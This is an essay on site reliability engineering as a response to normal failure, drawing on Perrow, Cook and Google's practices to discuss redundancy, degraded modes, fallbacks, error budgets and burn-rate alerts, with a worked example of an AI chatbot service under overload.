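# Site reliability engineering as a response to normal failure in large software systems

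## What site reliability engineering and normal accident theory are

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is an engineering discipline for running large internet services, such as web search and email, whose practitioners expect some failure at all times. Google began the practice in 2003, and many other companies have since adopted its name and methods. Normal accident theory is about twenty years older. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that certain technologies will eventually produce serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them.

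Site reliability engineering and normal accident theory both start from the fact that parts fail. Charles Perrow, who developed normal accident theory, concluded that some systems should not exist. Google's engineers, who developed site reliability engineering, concluded that they should build services that keep working when parts fail, and then change those services as fast as they could without making them too unreliable.

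### How a large internet service works

A large website runs on thousands of computers, partly because no single machine could carry the traffic and partly because machines break. Engineers install the same program on many servers so that any copy, called a replica, can answer any user. A load balancer spreads incoming requests across the replicas. It also sends each replica a small test request, called a health check, every few seconds and directs traffic away from any that does not respond. Switching from a failed part to a working one is called failover, and large companies arrange it for whole data centres as well as for single servers.

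Redundancy is appealing because a spare server can greatly reduce downtime. If each server works 99% of the time and servers fail independently, at least one of two works 1 − 0.01², or 99.99%, of the time. Engineers write this kind of capacity as N+M, where N servers carry the peak load and M more are held in reserve. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE at Google, said in an interview with his colleague Murphy in *In Conversation* that teams that do no such planning can expect frequent outages.

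Dependencies make a service less reliable. A single page may depend on a login service, a database and several other services, each with its own replicas and often its own team. If a page needs ten services that each work 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, all ten work together only about 99% of the time. Engineers therefore try to let a service keep running with reduced function, in a degraded mode. Sloss gives two examples from Google. On a slow network, its video calls lower the picture resolution and keep the sound. In Gmail, a large attachment may not load while the messages stay readable.

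A service's behavior also depends on its configuration, the settings separate from the program that control things like how long to wait for an answer or which users see a new feature. Engineers change both the program and its settings often, in many companies several times a day, and they leave much of the minute-by-minute control to software. *Constraints and Controls* (Nolan, 2020) describes a typical autoscaler, a program that adjusts the number of servers to the load. It keeps at least three servers running, adds more when processor use passes 60%, and then waits 120 seconds before acting again.

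Nolan, a reliability engineer, also describes how such a control took down the discussion site Reddit on 11 August 2016. Engineers doing maintenance on Zookeeper, the system that supplied Reddit's autoscaler with data, switched the autoscaler off so that it would not act on bad data. Another program, which managed the configuration of Reddit's machines, switched it back on, and the site went down. The arithmetic above does not cover an event like this, because it multiplies the failure rates of components and no component failed here.

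Feedback makes such surprises worse. *Complex* (Nolan, 2019) describes two pricing programs that were selling the same rare book on fly genetics. One set its price 2% below the competition, and the other 27% above the market price. Either program would have been harmless alone, but together they multiplied the price by 0.98 × 1.27, or about 1.24, in each full round, and the book ended up at more than $23 million.

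### How a company serves an AI model

Companies serve AI models from the same kind of system. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to find a cheaper flight for next week. The request first reaches a gateway, a layer of ordinary servers that checks the user's account, limits how many requests each customer may send, and routes the request to machines with spare capacity. Software behind the gateway then assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the service operator's instructions for how the model should behave, and adds the earlier conversation, the new message, and a description of the available tools.

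This input goes to machines that hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The calculation is too heavy for ordinary processors, so it runs on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once. A large model may need several accelerators for a single replica. They compute the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually for many users together. If the output contains a tool call, in this case a search of airline fares, ordinary software runs the search, adds the result to the input and sends it all through the model again. This loop may repeat many times before an answer goes back through the gateway.

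Most of this has an equivalent in the older kind of service. A new set of weights is a release, the system prompt is configuration, and the tools are dependencies. Replicas protect against a dead accelerator as they do against a dead server, but not against a flaw in the weights or the system prompt, because every replica shares it. The service can also return a fluent but wrong answer while every health check passes, and restarting the servers does not undo what a tool has already done, such as buying a ticket.

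### How SRE began

Before SRE, companies usually divided the work between developers, who wrote the software, and system administrators, who ran it. In the *Introduction* to Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Sloss criticizes this division for two reasons. Administrators did much of their work by hand, so their number had to grow with the traffic. Also, developers wanted to launch features, while administrators, who got the call when the service broke, preferred that nothing change. Administrators had some reason to be wary of changes, since Google found that roughly 70% of outages came from changes to a live system, though Sloss doesn't give the data behind this figure. They set up launch reviews, which might include a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers avoided these reviews by making fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental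 updates".

Sloss had worked only as a software engineer when he joined Google in 2003 and took charge of a team of seven. He designed the team for people like himself, who could program and would soon tire of doing the same task by hand. Google capped the team's operational work (answering alerts, handling tickets and doing manual chores) at 50% of its time and expected the engineers to spend the rest writing software that made such work unnecessary. When a service generated more operational work than that, the team returned the excess to the service's developers.

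The cap gave developers a reason to care how their software behaved after launch. Sloss told Murphy that he also threatened all the time to hand systems back to their developers. Reliability engineers could transfer freely between teams, and if a system was miserable to run, he would let them leave and return it to the people who had built it. Nolan describes a gentler control, the production readiness review, in which a reliability team examines a new service's design, dependencies, monitoring and release process with its developers before agreeing to support it. According to Sloss, the quarrel over launches ended with the error budget, an agreed amount of failure that developers may use up as they like before launches stop.

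Google's SRE group now has 4,000 engineers, according to the company's introduction to *Production Problems Are For All!*, a conversation with Sloss. In Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Sloss wrote that the company's computing power grew more than a thousandfold over twenty years while the effort per server fell. This fits his claim that under SRE, the number of staff grows more slowly than the systems they run. But Sloss is describing his own invention, and Google's hardware, software and income all changed over the same years, so his account is weak evidence of how much of the improvement came from SRE itself.

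### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow published his book in 1984 and an updated edition in 1999. He starts by listing what can fail: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. Designers know these can fail and add safeguards. But occasionally two or more failures, perhaps trivial ones, combine in a way nobody anticipated and get past the safeguards. He thinks whether this can happen, and how bad it becomes, depends on two properties of the system.

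Perrow (1999), in *Normal accidents*, calls the first property interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot see. In one of his examples, the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi that some charts misplaced. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, ran past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. No one had designed a path from the tank to the engine room, so no one was watching it. Perrow treats interactive complexity as a matter of degree and notes that even in very complex systems most interactions are planned and visible.

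The second property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal and little slack. A disturbance therefore spreads before anyone can work out what it is, and the only remedies are those designers built in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to improvise.

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* explains that complexity and tight coupling vary separately. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are simple, so everybody understands what is happening when it gives way, even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take an absent colleague's class. Most manufacturing is neither complex nor tightly coupled.

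From this, Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident. A system accident is "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures", a definition quoted from *Normal Accidents* in a 1985 review. A component failure accident happens when something breaks and the damage follows a path that people understand. They are far more common than system accidents, and Perrow thought them preventable. He classed some of the most famous disasters of the 1980s as component failure accidents, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. "Normal" in his title therefore means that an accident follows from the nature of the system, not that it happens often. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes. The failures that SRE deals with every day are normal in the ordinary sense of frequent, and the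 two meanings are easy to confuse.

Charles Perrow used Three Mile Island as his model of a system accident. Four things failed, three of which had failed before, and operators could have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

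The fourth failure was in a newly installed safety device, a fact Perrow emphasized. A safeguard can break like any other part, and it covers only the dangers its designers thought of. It also adds parts and connections, which create new ways for failures to interact. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, which partly melted the core.

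Dulac and colleagues accept the argument about redundancy but reject the conclusion Perrow drew from it. They point out that redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling, as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft far apart. This seems right, though Perrow also recommended simpler and more loosely coupled designs where possible. Dulac and colleagues also note that his definition leaves out accidents in which every part works as intended. The Reddit outage was an accident of this kind.

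Cloud services don't fit this argument neatly. Replicas, failover and autoscalers are the sort of added protection Perrow distrusted, and at Reddit one automatic control undid a precaution taken against another. But spare capacity and degraded modes also provide slack and alternative routes, which is what he meant by loose coupling.

### What an accident can cost

Perrow judged systems by their catastrophic potential as well as their structure. He considered how many people one accident could kill and how much land it could contaminate, and he gave particular weight to bystanders and future generations, who had no part in taking the risk. On these grounds he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but not complex systems with little catastrophic potential, such as universities. For other dangerous systems he proposed tighter regulation or redesign.

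SRE's founders drew a boundary that looks much like his. In a footnote, Google's *Preface* to the 2016 book excludes software for nuclear power plants, aircraft, medical equipment and other safety-critical systems from its discussion. Sloss holds that 100% is the wrong reliability target for basically everything, and names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. For *Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, Google interviewed engineers about their earlier jobs. One had worked on defence systems where a year of design commonly came before three weeks of coding, which the chapter contrasts with Google's habit of launching early and improving afterwards. Another had been a safety consultant in the British nuclear industry. Failure was not tolerated there because of the risk to workers and neighbours, whereas a failed web search delays someone by a few seconds and takes a second click.

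Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that error budgets worked well for web services that were largely stateless, meaning that they kept little data from one request to the next. Google's products now carry the risk of losses that must never occur, including privacy breaches and the destruction of data. This raises the question of whether SRE accepts failures as normal only where they do little harm.

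## Running a system that is always partly broken

The best-known argument that large systems always run with something broken comes from medicine. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist at the University of Chicago who studied accidents in patient care, made eighteen short points about hospitals, power generation and transport in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). No journal published them, according to Psych Safety's *Cook (1998) · How Complex Systems Fail*, but they circulated widely in fields from aviation to software.

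### From hospitals to websites

Cook starts with the defences people build around dangerous work, such as backup equipment, training and procedures. These stop most failures, so a catastrophe requires several failures at once, as in Perrow's theory. Because a single flaw usually does no visible harm, organizations leave many in place. Removing them all would cost too much, and nobody can easily tell beforehand which ones would contribute to an accident. The flaws also change as staff and equipment change. Cook concludes that "complex systems run as broken systems", which keep working because they contain redundancy and people compensate for the flaws.

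People are more helpful in Cook's account than in Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, where operators followed their training and made things worse. Cook's practitioners adapt the system from moment to moment by moving scarce resources to where they expect demand, preparing ways to retreat, and cutting back production when they notice early signs of trouble. They can do this well only if they have seen enough failures to know where the system's limits are.

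John Allspaw, an engineer who ran large websites, recommended Cook's essay to his profession in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a November 2009 post on the blog Kitchen Soap. He thought it should be required reading, though he doubted that Cook had web infrastructure in mind. He worried about how people would use Cook's warning that change introduces new kinds of failure, because he had often seen operations teams treat this as a reason to refuse changes when they should have been helping developers make each change less risky. Allspaw and Cook (2010) reprinted the essay as *How Complex Systems Fail*, a chapter of the book *Web Operations*. In Kitchen Soap's *Resilience Engineering* (2011), Allspaw pointed out that redundancy and fault tolerance are older than the web, and urged web engineers to learn from the fields that had studied them.

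Resilience engineering is the study of how organizations keep working when something surprises them. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system brittle if its performance collapses once events exceed what it can handle. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch past that limit by finding new resources or changing priorities, as an emergency room does after a mass-casualty event. Woods proposes measuring how close a system is to saturation, when current demands have used up its capacity to respond. He gives web companies as an example of organizations that accept small failures to learn from them. But Allspaw wrote or co-wrote both articles that Woods cites for this, so they are mainly evidence that engineers who already liked the theory found it useful.

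### How well the description fits software

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes a better test, which came from a workshop in New York in March 2017. Engineers from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX each presented an incident to the others and to researchers from Ohio State University, where Woods works.

In one incident, engineers wanted to set up a single test server. By default, their tools also pushed a new version of Apache, the program that answers web requests, to several hundred other servers, where it would not start. The servers failed in stages, ten minutes apart. The site stayed up because a handful of machines had a broken update process and so still ran the old version.

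All three incidents followed the pattern Cook describes. Several flaws had been present for weeks or months before a minor event brought them together. Queues and spare capacity absorbed the first effects until they were exhausted, and engineers gave up less important goals to protect more important ones. However, the companies chose the incidents, and engineers had contained each one before it became an outage, so it's unsurprising that the engineers look effective. The workshop's report states that without constant work by engineers, many internet platforms would stop within days and all of them within a year, but it gives no data for this.

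Some of the essay applies less well to software. Hospital staff see every patient, but software answers most requests with nobody watching, so engineers have to write many of the adaptations in advance. Copies of a program also share the same flaws, unlike surgeons. And Cook's claim that a catastrophe needs several failures is hard to test, because one can nearly always count more of them. In an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, a data file had doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software, according to Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*. This could be counted as one failure or two, or as three if one includes the software's inability to cope with an oversized file.

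I think the biggest difference between Cook's account and web engineering is in what "degraded" means. Cook's degraded state is mostly unplanned, and nobody has a full list of what is broken. Web engineers also build degraded modes on purpose and decide beforehand what to give up.

### Planning what to give up

*Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes such a plan at Meta, which had used it for over three years on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Developers first list a product's functions and separate the essential ones from those the product can do without for a while. In a messaging app, sending a message is essential, but showing whether the recipient is online is not. Developers then write a switch, called a knob, for each dispensable function. One knob stops a model from ranking the comments under a post and shows them in chronological order instead.

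To rank the knobs, developers turn each one on for a small group of users and measure how much computing it saves and how those users' behavior changes. Meta then groups the knobs into levels. Level 3, for events like New Year's Eve, is meant to save 5% of a product's demand. Level 2, for the loss of a data centre region, is meant to save 10%, and Level 1, for a global emergency, 20%. In one product, Level 1 cut the time people spent in the app by 11%.

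On 27 October 2022, an unexpected surge in Facebook traffic coincided with the daily peak. Operators turned on Level 3 at about 6:35 a.m. and Level 2 at about 7:15, and restored everything at about 8:00. Facebook stayed up. It might have stayed up anyway, but the load had come close to the point where Meta expected servers to slow down and fail.

Engineers also have to decide what a service does when it can't run a check, such as whether a message is spam or a password is correct. The service can fail open, which lets the request through, or fail closed, which blocks it. The choice should depend on which mistake would do more harm. A spam filter can usually fail open, since a few hours of spam are better than no email, but a password check has to fail closed. If nobody chooses, the result depends on how the program happens to handle errors. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public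 incident write-up* discusses a Google Cloud outage in which new code lacked error handling and a missing value crashed the program. If a program crashes before it can approve a request, the request is blocked, so the program has in effect failed closed.

When dropping functions doesn't free enough capacity, a service can shed load by rejecting some requests so it can answer the rest. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* suggests returning an error at once when more than a set number of requests are in progress. Answering the newest requests first can also help, because someone who has waited ten seconds for a search has probably reloaded the page. The rejection should include an instruction for the user's software to wait before trying again, or the retries will add to the overload.

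Serving stale data disrupts users less. Facebook's mobile apps keep copies of recent responses, and in an emergency Meta changes how old a copy may be before the app requests a new one. Stale data is fine for friends' posts but not for a bank balance. For incoming data, AWS's *Implement graceful degradation* suggests storing customers' requests in a queue while a service's main database is down. The service should then tell customers that it has received their requests, not that it has completed them.

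### An AI assistant under overload

Suppose a chatbot that can search for flights receives 1,000 requests a second. Sixty percent need one run of the model. The other 40% use tools and need three runs on average, because each tool result goes back through the model. That makes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 runs per request, or 1,800 runs a second, which is the most the accelerators can handle. By the time traffic rises above this level, the operators have already decided that the account check, the safety filter and conversations already under way are essential, and that both checks fail closed.

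The operators first switch off optional tools such as the fare search. If every request then needs only one model run, the same machines can answer 1,800 requests a second. The operators must also remove the tools from the model's input and add a statement that live fares are unavailable, since the model might otherwise invent a price. The assistant must tell the user that it cannot look up current fares and that any price it mentions may be out of date, and it must say where to look instead. In its guidance on AI agents, AWS similarly recommends that an agent switch to another tool or a manual process when a tool fails. If a purchase has already begun, the service should finish it or tell the user plainly whether it bought the ticket.

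If traffic keeps rising, the operators move conversations to a smaller model. If each run needs a quarter of the computing, capacity rises to 7,200 requests a second, provided the machines already hold the smaller model's weights. The operators must tell users that a simpler model is answering, that it may make more mistakes on hard questions, and that they can wait for the usual model. This notice should appear on every answer, because people copy answers and return to them later.

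Beyond that point, the service refuses new sessions, but people who are mid-conversation can continue. A newcomer should see immediately that the service is full, that it has not acted on the message, and roughly when to come back. Different users should get slightly different times so they don't all return at once.

This order suits casual questions. For an assistant that writes code or books travel, switching off the tools first would remove most of the product. For medical questions, it may be better to refuse new sessions before using a weaker model, because a confident wrong answer, unlike a refusal, does not send people elsewhere for help. tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's blog, adds that every fallback needs an owner, but the team that builds an AI feature rarely runs the screen where users see the notice.

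### Fallbacks that make an outage worse

Jacob Gabrielson, an Amazon engineer, writes in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* that the company's engineers almost never use fallbacks, which are different ways of getting the same result when the usual way fails. He had been making the case for years. The article grew out of a 2006 internal document called "Modes Considered Harmful", according to A Nickel's Worth's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019).

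His main example dates from around 2001, when Amazon's website began to show shipping speeds for every product. Each web server kept these in a cache, a store of recent results, because the database couldn't keep up with the website's traffic. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until the caches all failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The failure took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which needed the same database. Without the fallback to the database, customers would have missed only the shipping speeds.

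Gabrielson thinks the problem is general. Fallback code runs only in emergencies, which tests can't easily reproduce, and by the time it runs, the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it works. He would rather put the effort into making the main path more reliable.

This argument seems right about fallbacks that send work somewhere else, but weaker against modes that only do less work. Amazon's fallback moved the load to a database that engineers already knew was too weak for it. Meta's knobs mostly remove work, and Meza and colleagues found savings even in supporting services that had no knobs. In the AI example, switching off tools and refusing sessions remove work, while the smaller model is a true fallback. tianpan.co's *Your Fallback Path Is the Only Untested Code in Production* (2026) lists assumptions about such a fallback that can stop being true without anyone noticing.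 The smaller model's answers must still have the format that other software expects, for example, and its delays and costs must not cause a second failure. Even modes that only remove work can go wrong, and Google recommends having a quick way to turn off complicated ones.

The remedy in every case is to use the reduced mode before an emergency. Google suggests regularly running a few servers near overload. Meta turns its knobs on for all users once a quarter and accepts more complaints while they are on. Where a fallback is unavoidable, Gabrielson would run it continuously alongside the main path. For the AI assistant, that would mean sending some ordinary traffic to the smaller model every day. Meta's results suggest that such tests are worthwhile. When it emptied two data centre regions and turned on Level 2, four services saved between 2% and 8%. These weren't necessarily shortfalls from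 the nominal 10%, because services set their own targets, but savings do drift as developers change the software.

### Defects that people stop noticing

People who expect a system to be partly broken may stop treating the breakages as problems. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but the shuttles came back safely, and engineers and managers gradually accepted it. *On the Normalization of Deviance* (DevelopSense, 2023) quotes Vaughan attributing the *Challenger* launch to conformity with NASA's beliefs and rules rather than to managers knowingly breaking them. This makes the problem harder to prevent, because it can happen without anyone being reckless.

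*Normalization of deviance* (Luu, 2015) describes how commonly software companies use a library for labelling "flaky" tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail. The cause may be a quirk of the test or a real fault, and the label doesn't distinguish between them. Engineers at the design company Canva knew of a performance defect in the gateway that received users' requests, and had scheduled a repair. Before they made it, traffic jumped to 1.5 million requests a second, three times the usual peak, and the defect made the resulting outage worse (Surfing Complexity, *The Canva outage*). *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier on Security, 2016) finds that the seven causes of normalized deviance John Banja identified in medicine also occur in IT, including workers' fear of speaking up.

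One reply, from Cook's essay, is that reviews nearly always find near misses before an accident, and hindsight makes the important flaw look obvious when it was one of many. That is fair to Canva's engineers, who could not repair everything at once, but it is less convincing when evidence accumulates that a safety margin is shrinking. Woods himself cites the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* as a case in which an organization under pressure to produce discounted such evidence. Cook also warned web engineers, in a talk reported by Miller (2013) in *The Experience*, that because accidents are rare, people don't know exactly where the boundary is and keep using up their safety margin.

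Engineers can guard against this more easily when they have planned the degraded mode, because they can write down when it should start and end. Google advises keeping such modes rare and setting an alert for when too many servers enter one. A team can set similar limits on a known defect by giving it an owner, a repair date and a measurement that would show it getting worse. But the team can enforce these limits only if it has decided, in numbers, how much failure it will accept.

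## Deciding how much failure to allow

SRE teams decide how much failure to accept by choosing something to measure and setting a target for it. A service level indicator (SLI) is a measure of how well a service is doing. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends writing it as good events divided by all events, such as the share of requests that succeed or the share answered within 100 milliseconds. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for an indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% of requests over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure the objective permits, which is one minus the objective, or 0.1% of requests in this example.

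People often confuse objectives with service level agreements (SLAs), which are contracts that attach consequences, usually refunds or penalties, to a missed target. Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests asking what happens if the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an objective. Google Search has no SLA with the public, but its engineers still set objectives for it. A company that has promised customers 99.9% usually aims higher internally, so it can deal with a problem before it owes anyone money.

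### Counting failures

Engineers calculate availability in two ways:

- by time: uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime)
- by requests: successful requests ÷ all requests

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so an objective of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. Google mostly counts requests rather than minutes, because a service that runs all over the world is nearly always up somewhere. In an example from Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service with a target of 99.99% that receives 2.5 million requests a day can return 250 errors a day. Counting requests also gives more weight to busy hours, so a ten-minute outage at 4 a.m. uses much less of the allowed failure than one at the evening peak.

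Measured reliability also depends on where engineers measure it. A server's log misses requests that never reached the server. An automated probe, which sends test requests from outside, catches those failures but may miss a fault that affects only some users. Code running in the user's browser comes closest to measuring what people experience, but engineers have to build and maintain it. An average is a poor indicator of speed. In an example from Google, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take twenty times as long. Engineers therefore often set two thresholds, such as 90% of requests within 100 milliseconds and 99% within 400.

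### Setting the target

Google gives several reasons for aiming for less than 100% reliability. Redundant parts sometimes fail together. Users also reach the service through internet providers, whose typical error rates Google measured at between 0.01% and 1%, so users can't notice if the service's own error rate falls much below that. A step up in reliability may also cost a hundred times as much as the step before. Finally, a team that wasn't allowed any failures couldn't make any changes.

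Someone with the power to trade reliability against new features, normally the product owner, should set the target. In Google's example, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% for a service with revenue of $1 million would let it serve another 0.09% of requests, worth $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. This calculation assumes that every request has the same value and that a failure loses only that request's revenue. It leaves out customers who switch to a competitor because of failures, so the decision also depends on what competitors offer and what users expect. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business products because YouTube was still changing quickly.

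A team with no better information can base its first objective on current performance. In Google's example, a mobile game's servers received 3,663,253 requests in four weeks and answered 97.123% of them successfully. The team rounds down to an objective of 97%, which gives it an error budget of 109,897 failures over the same period. Google's first SRE book advised against choosing targets this way, because a team may commit to a level it can maintain only through heroic effort. The later workbook accepts current performance as a starting point if the team revises the target afterwards, for instance by checking whether days with many support complaints are also days when the service used a lot of its error budget.

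The team must also choose the period that the error budget covers. Google suggests a rolling window of four weeks, which always contains the same number of weekends. With calendar months, a service that fails badly on the 31st has a full budget again on the 1st, even though its users still remember the failure.

### Agreeing what happens when the budget runs out

A target has little effect unless people have agreed what they will do when the service misses it. Google recommends a written policy that product managers, developers and reliability engineers all approve. Negotiating the policy also helps show whether the target is set at the right level. If the developers think the policy would stop too many launches, or the reliability engineers think they could meet the target only by exhausting themselves, they can argue for a looser target. If the product manager thinks many users would suffer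 before the policy took effect, the target is too loose.

Under the policy, once developers have used up the error budget, they stop releasing features and work on reliability until the service is back within its objective. To avoid a sudden halt, some teams slow releases as the budget shrinks. Failures the developers did not cause, such as network outages, also count against the budget, because Google wants everyone to share responsibility for uptime.

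The error budget gives developers a reason to test their own work, since a careless release in the first month of a quarter may delay one they care about in the third. But it works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch, as Google admits in a parenthesis.

### Noticing in time

A team that looked at its budget once a month would often find it already gone. Engineers therefore measure the burn rate, which is how fast a service is using its budget compared with the rate that would use exactly all of it by the end of the period:

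- burn rate = error rate ÷ (1 − objective)
- share of budget spent = burn rate × time elapsed ÷ length of the period

With an objective of 99.9%, an error rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1, and an error rate of 1.44% is a burn rate of 14.4. A 30-day budget covers 720 hours, so if traffic is steady, one hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2%, of the budget. At that rate the whole budget would last 50 hours.

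Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains why simpler alerts work badly. An alert that fires whenever the error rate exceeds 0.1% over ten minutes can go off when the service has used only 0.02% of its monthly error budget. A team could receive 144 such alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its objective. If the alert instead waits for an hour of continuous errors, a total outage will have used about 140% of the budget before the alert fires.

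Google recommends setting alerts at several burn rates. Each alert fires only when the rate is high over both a long window, which shows that the problem is significant, and a short window, which shows that it is still happening.

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget spent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Call an engineer now |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Call an engineer now |
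| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket for a working day |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket for a working day |

These settings don't suit every service. If a service receives only ten requests an hour and has an objective of 99.9%, a single failure uses 13.9% of its monthly budget and pages an engineer. With an objective of 90%, a total outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, so the one-hour alert never goes off. At 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, before anyone could respond. The only defence at that level is to make total outages very unlikely, for example by releasing each change to 1% of users first. A change that breaks everything for those users takes 43 minutes to use up the same budget.

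### Why a service can be too reliable

Google treats an availability target as "both a minimum and a maximum". A service with a target of 99.99% should do slightly better than that but not much better, because if it fails far less than the target allows, its developers could have released more features or spent less on spare machines.

Another reason to limit reliability is that users come to depend on the reliability they get, whatever the company has promised. Chubby is an internal Google service that programs on different machines use to coordinate, for example to agree which of them is in charge. Its global version failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways the public could see. Google responded with planned outages. If real failures have not lowered Chubby's availability to its objective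 in a given quarter, engineers deliberately switch it off for a while. Teams that have added an unreasonable dependency find out soon after adding it, when engineers are ready to switch Chubby back on.

In Perrow's terms, this is a way to find unplanned tight coupling. It suits a service whose users are colleagues who can fix their own programs, but it would be hard to justify to paying customers. Google also suggests milder measures, such as limiting how many requests a user may send.

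### Who gets the failures

A percentage doesn't show how failures are distributed. Desai (2020), in *When SLOs Attack*, points out that objectives rest on assumptions that are often false, including that errors are spread evenly and that all requests matter equally. Suppose 10,000 customers send the same amount of traffic to a service with an objective of 99.9%. The service meets the objective if every customer loses one request in a thousand, or if ten customers get only errors all month and the rest get none.

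Google's answer is to measure in smaller groups. A team can set separate objectives for different kinds of request, so that a failed payment counts for more than a failed check for new mail, or it can track how many customers individually received the promised level. Tracking individual customers would reveal the ten unlucky customers above if they send enough traffic. It works less well for small customers, because someone who sends twenty requests a month and loses one has had 95% availability, which may mean nothing. I think measuring in smaller groups is an improvement, but someone has to choose the right groups in advance.

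### Large outages

Error budgets also work poorly for rare disasters. At a 99.9% target, a 24-hour outage uses about 33 times the monthly budget of 43.2 minutes. The service would then have to run perfectly for the next 999 days to bring its average back to 99.9%. A company is unlikely to stop releasing features for that long. With a rolling 30-day window, the outage drops out of the calculation after a month, and the team has a full budget again. A one-hour outage would stop releases for about as long, since it also exceeds the monthly budget. The budget still measures how bad each outage was, but the team responds to both in the same way unless its policy has a separate rule for major incidents.

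Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, makes a broader objection in Surfing Complexity's *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich*. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a study of workplace accidents in 1931. He found 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury, and concluded that preventing the small accidents would prevent the serious ones. Hochstein thinks error budgets tacitly rely on the same belief. They direct attention to small, frequent failures, while near misses don't count against the budget. If small failures don't predict large ones, a team can stay within its budget for years without reducing its risk of a major outage.

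He takes several counterexamples from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone six years without an injury or incident before it exploded in 2010. Airlines with more nonfatal incidents had a lower risk of passenger deaths, and a study of Finnish construction also found fewer deaths where there were more accidents. British construction companies with a zero-accident policy had more major injuries and deaths than companies without one.

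These cases are good evidence against a fixed ratio, but weaker evidence that engineers can learn nothing from small failures, because a company that records many minor accidents may just be more honest or more careful. Hochstein also gives no data on software. One can defend error budgets without sharing Heinrich's belief, since their original purpose was to settle arguments about launches.

But Google also uses budgets to choose what to repair, and the objection is stronger there. In the mobile game example, a bad release uses up 13% of the four-week budget. A failed database server uses up 65%, because restoring the data takes 20 hours. Releases go wrong two or three times a year, while the server has failed once in five years, so Google concludes that releases deserve attention first. That is reasonable for failures that have happened often enough to estimate their frequency. But one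 server failure in five years is very little to base an estimate on, and the method gives no weight to failures that have not happened yet, such as an unreadable backup.

An outage at Google in 2021 shows how this can happen. According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss's article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, a program that reduced unused computing quotas received wrong data about a critical service and calculated a new quota far below what the service needed. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody was notified. The pending cut used none of the error budget during those weeks, then caused a major outage when it took effect. Engineers later analyzed the program, which led to changes elsewhere in the system that a different objective for the program would not have produced.

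Hochstein would rather give engineers time to investigate clues, such as a near miss or an odd remark in a chat channel. He grants that error budgets can help in companies where developers don't run their own software or lack the authority to put reliability first, the conditions under which Google invented them. A team can use both methods, but one with little time will probably favor error budgets because they produce a number for its managers.

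### Failures that don't belong in the budget

Google's SRE book notes that the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm. Its example is an app for managing contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, users are annoyed and engineers should fix the fault quickly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers find the cause. They deliberately use up some of the availability budget to prevent more contacts from being exposed.

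Falzone and Treynor Sloss go further and assign "error budgets of zero" to losses that must never occur, including privacy breaches, data loss and failures of regulatory compliance. This is a notable change for a discipline whose founder called 100% the wrong reliability target for almost everything.

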